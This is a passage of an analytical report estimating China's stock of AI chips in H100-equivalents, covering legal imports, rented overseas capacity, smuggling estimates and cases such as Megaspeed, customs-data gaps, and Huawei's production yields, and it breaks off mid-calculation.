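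A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's estimate cites an official figure of 1.59 million petaflops for China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). The figure comes from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration. It equals 1.6 million H100s if the speech meant 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if it meant 8-bit operations. The higher number is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

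### How the estimates compare

The table shows these counts alongside the totals for the world and the United States. The Chinese quantities attributed to Epoch AI were converted from its published shares and comparisons.

| Estimate | Date of estimate | What it covers | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Epoch AI | 6 April 2026 | Legal imports and Huawei chips, to end of 2025 | about 1.2 million | – | just over 5% |
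| China, Epoch AI | 29 April 2026 | The same, with smuggled chips | about 1.9 million | smuggled part only: 290,000 to 1.6 million | about 9% |
| China, ChinaTalk | Spring 2026 | All chips inside China | 1.8 million | 1.1 to 3.0 million (by addition) | about 9% |
| China, ChinaTalk | Spring 2026 | The same, with rented chips | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | about 14% |
| China, Epoch AI | 27 October 2026 | Customs records and Chinese production, since 2022 | – | – | about 10% |
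| United States, Epoch AI | 27 October 2026 | Customs records, since 2022 | – | – | 72% |
| World, Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Chips from five companies | over 15 million | – | 100% |
| World, Epoch AI as cited by ChinaTalk | Spring 2026 | The same, to end of 2025 | about 20 million | – | 100% |

The estimates for China mostly agree when they cover the same chips. ChinaTalk estimates that legal imports and Chinese-designed chips total 1.37 million H100-equivalents. Without the nine smaller designers, which Epoch AI does not track, the total is 1.16 million, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. This match is weak confirmation, however, because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei numbers from Epoch AI. The customs count is a better check on the share because it uses records that neither of the earlier estimates used.

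Epoch AI found in November 2026 that global computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 32 million by the middle of 2026, though this is an extrapolation.

### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% by peak speed, according to 何's account of the customs data. On those figures, the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. Chinese buyers could legally buy the H20 but not the faster H100, and many chips from Chinese designers are even slower than the H20.

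Comparing chips by memory bandwidth gives yet another estimate. The next table converts the four models that make up most of ChinaTalk's count of legal imports and Chinese designs into H100 equivalents, first by peak 8-bit speed and then by memory bandwidth. The bandwidths for Huawei's chips come from Blablová and Rahman (2025), *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and those for Nvidia's chips come from Nvidia's specifications.

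| Chip | Number in China | H100s by peak speed | H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1,785,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 287,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 621,000 |
| Total | 2.9 million | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |

The same chips are equivalent to one million H100s for work limited by arithmetic speed, such as training, and nearly three million for work limited by memory bandwidth, such as writing long answers for a few users at a time. Which company is China's main supplier also depends on the measure. Huawei provided about two-thirds of the rated arithmetic speed in this table, and Nvidia provided about two-thirds of the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's statement that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing in China is true only of rated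 arithmetic speed, as Epoch AI points out.

Counting chips by memory bandwidth instead of peak speed would probably also raise China's share of the world total. Measured in H100s, an H20 counts for eight times as much by bandwidth as by speed. Nvidia's B200, which Chinese companies can't buy legally, counts for about the same on either measure, since it has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 and 2.3 times the peak speed.

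The peak speeds of Chinese chips are uncertain. Published 16-bit speeds for the Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the version. You et al. found no 8-bit figure for the 910C and assumed it was twice the 16-bit figure. Actual performance may differ from these peak speeds. In tests by DeepSeek, which Blablová and Rahman cite, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, whereas ChinaTalk's conversion uses 77%. At 60%, the 650,000 chips in the table would equal 390,000 H100s rather than 499,000. Huawei's software, which developers often describe as unstable and poorly documented, can widen the gap for anyone without the time to work around its problems.

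The total also depends on how many older chips still work. ChinaTalk counts every chip Chinese companies have acquired, without deducting those that have burned out. Almost half of the legal imports it counts, measured in H100-equivalents, date from before 2024. Leaving out these older imports would cut its figure for chips inside China from 1.8 million to 1.6 million. The problem is smaller for the world as a whole because the global stock has grown so fast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of it is less than a year old.

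### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used a subsidiary in Singapore to rent more than 2,000 Nvidia B200s in Norway from the British company Nscale, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). A sales count would assign these chips to their owner and a customs count would assign them to Norway, so neither would link them to China. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) acknowledges this limitation, since it tracks who owns chips and most leading AI developers do not own the ones they use.

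For some purposes, it makes sense to leave rented chips out of China's stock. The provider can end the contract, and a government can order it to do so, whereas the US government cannot switch off chips that are already in China. But an estimate of how large a model a Chinese company could train this year needs to include rented chips.

Adding up documented deals gives a minimum. The Norwegian deal adds only about 5,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's simulation reaches a million mainly by counting much larger projects in Southeast Asia, especially a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It also counts projects by Tencent and Alibaba, and uses tender documents and press reports to set ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then multiplies the sum by a factor for undiscovered deals to turn the minimum into an estimate. That factor is a guess,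 which is one reason the interval runs from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates an upper limit by starting with all the AI chips in the world and removing those that Chinese companies could not have rented. About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that American AI laboratories have reserved leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent. Chinese customers share those 9 million with everyone else, so their actual use must be far lower, but the calculation doesn't show how much lower.

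The four largest American cloud providers could narrow the range at once by disclosing what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, but none would tell Zakaria when asked. The US government does not seem to have had complete information either. In August 2026, BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*), three months before it issued its rule on the practice.

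ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips were much use for large-scale training, because data takes time to travel between China and a distant data centre. This seems wrong when a company rents a whole cluster, because the chips in a training run exchange data mostly with one another, inside the same building. A delay between that building and an engineer in Beijing hardly matters. A reader of the article made a similar objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

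### Almost half from smuggling and rental

Smuggled and rented chips are the two least visible sources of China's computing power. Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS smuggling estimate, wrote in November 2026 that together they "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute" (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). ChinaTalk's central figures put the share at 52%, and its intervals allow for anything from about a third to three-quarters.

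Counting smuggled and rented chips together is useful because analysts can't always tell them apart. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025, about 50,000 of the chips were missing. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the missing chips. Those chips would count as rented if they were serving Chinese customers from Southeast Asia and as smuggled if they had gone to China, but the combined total would be the same. An analyst who added a smuggling estimate from one source to a rental estimate from another could count them twice.

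Grunewald's share may be too low. More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, according to *No Red Flags*, a December article from SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The chips in Epoch AI's sales data total 15 million H100-equivalents and drew about 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 2.2 million H100-equivalents if all of it went to the chips, or perhaps half as many if it also had to run the rest of each server and the cooling. Even the lower figure is well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled through 2025, though it falls within that estimate's interval and may include chips that arrived in 2026.

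### The forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 depended heavily on which chips the US government would let Nvidia sell to China. In October 2025 it was considering allowing sales of the B30A, which has half the performance of Nvidia's B300. *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, predicted that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if exports stopped, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell B30As in large numbers.

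President Trump allowed the H200 instead, but it has not so far become China's largest source of new computing, as it was reasonable to expect early in 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, which adds about 2% to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside the country. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that another 600,000 were in Hong Kong. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had each received roughly 10,000, which fits Grunewald's total if there were about four of them.

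If Beijing admitted all the chips in Hong Kong, the stock inside China would grow by about a third. That decision could make any estimate of the stock out of date within weeks, and it would not appear in American licensing data.

Forecasts of Chinese production have had a smaller effect on the total. David Feith wrote for the Hudson Institute in June that the Institute for Progress expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. That is roughly 160,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 17 million. In September, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia alone.

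So far in 2026, American supply has grown at least as fast as these comparisons imply. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter. That is about as much computing power as all the AI chips in China provided at the end of 2025.

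## How many AI chips have been smuggled into China?

Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China by the end of 2025. The most detailed public model, which Epoch AI released in April 2026, gives a median of 466,000 chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s. Its 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The cases that prosecutors and reporters have described add up to less than half of the median. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, and most of the uncertainty is about its size.

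These figures leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The estimates of 2023 and 2025

According to Epoch AI, CNAS thought in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small but expected larger operations later. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) came to a similar view that year. Until October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good for training as the restricted chips, so they had little reason to buy smuggled ones.

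Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist returned to the question in June 2025 with CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but considered anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible. In their median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40%.

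Part of their argument was indirect. China has a long history of smuggling American technology, and its AI developers strongly preferred Nvidia's chips. Of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China whose hardware was known, only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

The direct evidence came mostly from reporters. Six news outlets had independently described large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s and another order worth $103 million. Singapore had arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. One Chinese start-up founder guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China.

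Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings offered about 1,200 chips on average and card listings about 400. Together, the listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS had good reason to call this data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate and two sellers can advertise the same chips. A listing also shows stock on only one day, which could be much less than a year's sales.

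The CNAS model covers two smuggling routes. In one, buyers get fairly small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, cloud companies in third countries order large quantities and send part of them on to China. CNAS ran a Monte Carlo simulation of both routes to get a distribution for the total number of chips smuggled.

The basic calculation for a market of resellers is the number of vendors times the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI, which took over CNAS's assumptions for 2024, uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors and generally 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. The geometric middle of each range (the square root of its low end times its high end) gives:

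75 vendors × 1,565 chips per vendor ≈ 117,000 chips

The estimate would range from about 8,000 chips with both inputs at the bottom of their ranges to 1.8 million with both at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show why Epoch AI's 90% interval for the CNAS estimate is so wide, from about 20,000 to 800,000 chips.

The number of vendors is the better-supported input. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later and spoke to 11. Sales per vendor are much harder to estimate, because many sellers had a few dozen chips while one described a single order for 2,000. A few very large vendors could account for most of the trade, and reporters might not meet any of them.

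### Chips that left the legal supply chain

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, using evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain outside China and evidence of chips reaching buyers inside China. For the first estimate, it compiled 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or reporters alleged that chips had been diverted, excluding attempts it knew had failed.

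| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | US indictment of employees |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Press reports and a criminal investigation; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | Accusations in Singapore; the chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
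| Eight smaller cases | about 17,000 | about 17,000 | Other allegations and press interviews |
| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power in the table, and neither is proven. Hao Global, the only entry that Epoch AI attributes to a plea deal, accounts for less than 1%.

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. Grunewald writes that US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling in March 2026, in a case involving roughly $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate. But prosecutors also allege that an intermediary had no capacity to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between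 half and all of the $2.5 billion worth was diverted.

Grunewald argues for a high figure based on data-centre capacity. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received servers that would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. If the reported amount is right, the servers would have filled a large part of the country's data centres and been hard to miss, though this doesn't establish where they went.

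To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI makes two corrections. Some alleged diversions may not have happened or may not have ended in China, and some smuggling has never come to light:

smuggled total = chips in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

A simplified version starts with three-quarters of the Supermicro chips (about 106,000 H100-equivalents), half of the missing Megaspeed chips (56,000) and all the smaller cases (30,000). That makes roughly 191,000. Epoch AI also applies a general discount for inaccurate allegations, with a median accuracy of 80%, which leaves about 153,000. The answer then depends on the detection rate:

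| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 50% | 310,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of this side gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the simplified version captures most of what the model does. The range of detection rates alone would produce an interval almost as wide.

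The evidence for those rates is thin. Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25% is influenced by estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects a higher rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments, whereas drugs that have already been consumed leave less to find. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80%, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%. In the simplified version, a ceiling of 60% would raise the lowest estimate from 190,000 to about 255,000.

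CNAS gave a reason to suspect that the detection rate is low. It calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases had probably made more than twice what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year. But a single rate may not fit all smuggling. At 25%, there are three undetected chips for every detected one. Two operations account for nearly all the known chips, so the undetected ones would have to come from either several more operations of that size or a very large number of small ones. Big operations seem easier to notice, in which case a multiplier of four is too high for them.

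Detection also takes time. BIS stopped Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment made the case public, and other investigations may still be secret. Charges in November 2026 involved 917 servers, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, a common number, that would be about 7,300 chips. A new case like this doesn't by itself raise Epoch AI's estimated total, because the chips move from its existing allowance for undetected cases to the list of known ones.

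Grunewald reports a much larger allegation. Two people told The Information that Chinese companies had moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Some of these may be chips that Megaspeed bought. If the allegation is true and none of the chips overlap with other known cases, the known cases would total nearly 400,000 chips, or 85% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Either that estimate would then be too low, or very little smuggling would remain undetected.

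### Chips on sale in China

To estimate smuggling from sales inside China, Epoch AI extends the CNAS calculation, which multiplies the number of vendors by the volume each sells, to 2025. Reporters counted vendors less often that year, so Epoch AI widens the range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200. It also raises the maximum sales per vendor for April to July, when the US government restricted the H20 and Chinese demand for smuggled chips rose.

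That adjustment is based on a Financial Times investigation, which found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in those months. One reseller reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of those sales. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, so this reseller would have sold roughly 9,600 in a quarter. At that rate, it would sell about 38,000 a year, close to the 40,000 that Epoch AI uses as a near-maximum.

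Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so $1 billion of black-market sales means fewer chips than $1 billion of purchases from the manufacturer.

The uncertainty in the total also depends on how much vendors' sales are assumed to vary together. Epoch AI gives each vendor its own variation plus a shock that affects the whole market. Treating vendors as fully independent would understate the uncertainty, because large and small sellers would average out, while using one draw to set the average for every vendor, as the CNAS model does, would overstate it.

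Some companies may also import chips without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle 82% of the trade, with a 90% interval of 57 to 96%. Dividing the 117,000 chips from the simple calculation by 0.82 gives about 143,000 for 2024. The full resale model covers both years and gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two sides, giving more weight to the diversion side because it includes specific quantities from indictments. The resulting median, 660,000, is closer to the resale median than to the diversion median of 530,000, even though the diversion side has more weight. This happens because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging draws pulls the median up towards the mean.

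Averaging also narrows the interval, and it is the weakest step in the model. It is justified if the two estimates have independent errors that partly cancel out, but harder to justify if one estimate is better than the other and nobody knows which. In that case, one could take each draw from one of the two estimates at random. By a rough calculation, this gives a median of about 600,000 and an interval of 200,000 to 1.9 million. The median hardly changes, but the low end of the interval falls by almost a third.

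This affects Epoch AI's claim that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. Its own 90% interval begins at 290,000, which leaves about a 5% chance that the total is lower. The alternative blend would raise that chance to perhaps 15%. That is still good support for large-scale smuggling, but "almost certain" is somewhat stronger than the model supports.

### Three estimates that share a starting point

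The table gives medians with 90% intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI compares them.

| | CNAS (June 2025) | ChinaTalk (spring 2026) | Epoch AI (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| Chips, both years | – | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) |
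| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The medians are close, but the three estimates are far from independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and projected it forward to get its 2025 figure. Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for vendors and sales. Epoch AI's case table includes the $120 million and $103 million orders that CNAS cites, and it also seems to include the $390 million Singapore case, as two entries worth $250 million and $140 million. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria also commented on Epoch AI's work before publication.

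If 2024 news reports exaggerated the number of active vendors, all three estimates would be too high. The diversion side of Epoch AI's estimate adds the most new information, mainly from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 looks too narrow. Its upper bound is about three times its lower bound, whereas the upper bound of the CNAS interval for 2024 is 45 times the lower bound. A projection can't normally be more certain than the figure it starts from. ChinaTalk may have treated the CNAS median as known when it estimated the growth since then.

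Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 54% higher in computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The evidence favours that assumption. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after model on the Chinese market, and most of the missing Megaspeed chips also seem to be Blackwells.

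Estimates imply a large increase in smuggling from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled computing power tripled, and attributes part of the increase to the restriction on H20 chips, which removed the best legal alternative. It didn't predict whether the growth would continue, because the United States had since formally loosened the controls and broken up several large smuggling operations.

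### Gaps in the trade statistics

Customs records can provide evidence of smuggling even when no smuggler is caught and no vendor is willing to talk. For example, Juniewicz found a gap of roughly $3 billion between the Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. That would buy around 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average price implied by Epoch AI's Supermicro entry.

The figure of 100,000 chips is more of a ceiling than an estimate, because the category includes ordinary servers. Analysts also cannot add it to the case totals, because some chips may be counted in both. Even if smuggling explained the whole gap, those chips would make up less than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

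A surge in trade is weaker evidence of smuggling than a mismatch. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Malaysia was building data centres very quickly, and buyers had good reason to stock up before the Diffusion Rule took effect. Taiwan's export figures would be the same if every server had stayed in Malaysia. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits and 30 days' notice for exports of American AI chips, which should make its export records more useful.

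Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis point to an even larger mismatch in their December 2026 article. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. They also give an innocent explanation for much of the gap. China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as Taiwanese in Chinese statistics and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwanese ones, whether or not the trade was legal.

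Their better evidence is the average price per unit in the Indonesian and Malaysian shipments, $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of a server full of AI chips and far too high for an ordinary one. The average rose sharply in 2026, and they put the suspicious trade in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for that year.

Their claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China draws partly on private sources, so outsiders can't fully check it. But it may be easier to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate than it looks. A recorded shipment of Nvidia's GB300s implies a price of about $45,000 each, at which $11 billion would buy roughly 245,000 chips. If each counts for 2.3 H100s, like a B200, they equal about 560,000 H100s. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 through 2025 brings the total to 1.2 million. That is close to the 1.1 million or so that 1.5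 gigawatts could support if it also had to power the rest of each server and the cooling.

This calculation is only a rough consistency check, since some of the $11 billion will have been spent on ordinary servers or on chips that never reached China. If it is about right, smugglers moved nearly as much computing power in 2026 as in the previous two years combined.

### Contracts and shipping records

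C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade through public records, published a study of individual transactions in September. It searched Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. It also used Southeast Asian and Indian trade data from 2023 to 2025 to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went on to Hong Kong or mainland China.

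C4ADS counted 56 chips over six and a half months, a tiny fraction of the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. C4ADS included only chips that a document explicitly mentions, and it considers its figures almost certainly too low. Public contracts also cover few private companies, which probably buy most of the chips. Researchers can't use these contracts to measure the size of the trade, but they can use them to identify buyers. Most of the institutions in the C4ADS sample had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

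Costello traced a similar network in military and government procurement, covering 374 companies. Both studies are partly connected to the evidence behind the models, because C4ADS also helped The New York Times with its August 2024 investigation, identifying 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. CNAS and Epoch AI used the vendor interviews from that investigation in their estimates.

Financial documents occasionally reveal much larger holdings. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings show Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

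### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents chips to Alibaba and others, is the best test of how much can be learned from public evidence, because there are customs data, company inspections and a government investigation to draw on. Its recorded imports from its founding in 2023 to November 2025 were at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. According to Thairath, Bloomberg derived these figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. More than half of the chips were Blackwells.

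US officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to a government statement summarised in TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement*. The broadcaster CNA reports in *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) that officials also checked Megaspeed in person in Singapore in June 2025. The Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation.

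Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites in late 2025 and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia nevertheless told Bloomberg in mid-November that everything was where it should be, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't give a number. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had counted every one.

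Stanciuc also relays Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia had given US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. This could explain the November statement. If Nvidia checked what it saw against an incomplete sales list, it could have found everything on the list without looking for the other 50,000. This explanation is an inference from two matching numbers, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

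Some of the missing chips may have been newly delivered and not yet unpacked, rather than smuggled. Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025 alone. If the total of 136,000 includes them, as its dates suggest, they could account for about a third of the missing chips. However, these imports came five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia says that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements.

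Other details count against Nvidia's account. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that Nvidia's lawyers had halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let inspectors open some boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up at data centres in Shanghai. Huang testified that the inspectors had found no evidence of diversion and that he had not believed Megaspeed was sending chips to China.

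Megaspeed denies smuggling. In December 2025 it said that reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months had found no evidence of violations (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). In November 2026 the company hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips (Cheong, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, 2026). Singapore's police investigated one of Megaspeed's executives and found insufficient evidence of offences relating to the company, but the Singapore government said on 31 October that its inquiries into Megaspeed were continuing.

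A new inventory may not establish what happened in 2025, because the hardware could have been moved since then. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that by February 2026 one landlord had given another tenant all 68.4 megawatts it had set aside for Megaspeed.

The US government put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in late November. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The rule contains no finding that diversion took place. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement that 17 defendants had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. That supports the view that smuggling is widespread,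 but charges against others don't show what Megaspeed did with its 50,000 chips.

Nvidia has generally said that there is little or no evidence of diversion. Huang said in May 2025 that he had seen none, months after the first press investigations, and in November 2026 Nvidia called the claims about Megaspeed "thoroughly investigated and debunked". Nvidia knows its sales better than any outside analyst, but it earns money from the customers under suspicion and has lobbied to sell more chips to China. It has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues take this as a sign that Nvidia knows how risky those sales are. But the November 2026 rule had just added licence requirements for several countries in the region, which would explain the halt equally well.

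The number of chips Megaspeed diverted matters for the national estimate because each chip in a known case also represents undetected ones. In the simplified calculation with a 25% detection rate, the total is about 430,000 H100-equivalents if Megaspeed diverted nothing and 790,000 if it diverted all 50,000 missing chips. Epoch AI allows for any number from zero to 50,000. Nvidia's later statements are a reason to give more weight to the lower half of that range, but they don't include the site-by-site chip count needed to rule out the upper half.

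## How many AI chips can China make for itself?

Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined peak speed of 880,000 H100s, according to a September estimate by Epoch AI. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips will contain high-bandwidth memory made in China. The rest will need either foreign memory, which is running out, or a slower kind of memory.

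Huawei publishes no production figures, so analysts estimate its output from the parts that go into a chip. Their forecasts for the same year have differed by a factor of four or more, largely because the analysts counted different parts.

### From wafer to finished chip

A factory prints processor dies on round silicon wafers and then cuts them apart. Huawei's main manufacturer is the Chinese company SMIC. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip contains one die of 666 mm², and the faster 910C contains two. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from early 2025, about 80 such dies fit on a wafer. Industry sources told CSIS that only 20% of SMIC's dies worked fully, and that 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. One wafer therefore gives:

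80 dies × 20% ÷ 2 dies per chip × 75% = 6 finished chips

Sources disagree about the 20% yield, the share of chips that work. The Financial Times reported 40% in February 2025, a figure CSIS's sources rejected. An analyst at Mizuho Securities estimated around 30% for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

SMIC's phone chips offer a rough check. Defects land on a wafer at random, so large dies are more likely to contain one:

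yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

CSIS puts SMIC's yield on phone chips at 50 to 70%, and a recent Huawei phone chip has an area of 137 mm². At the same defect rate, a 70% yield on that chip implies a yield of about 18% on an Ascend die. For the Ascend yield to be 40%, the phone chip's yield would have to be 83%, well above CSIS's range. The lower figure for the Ascend yield is therefore more likely, at least for early 2025.

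Each 910C also needs 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight stacks of 16. The number of finished chips depends on whichever part runs out first:

finished chips = share surviving packaging × the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

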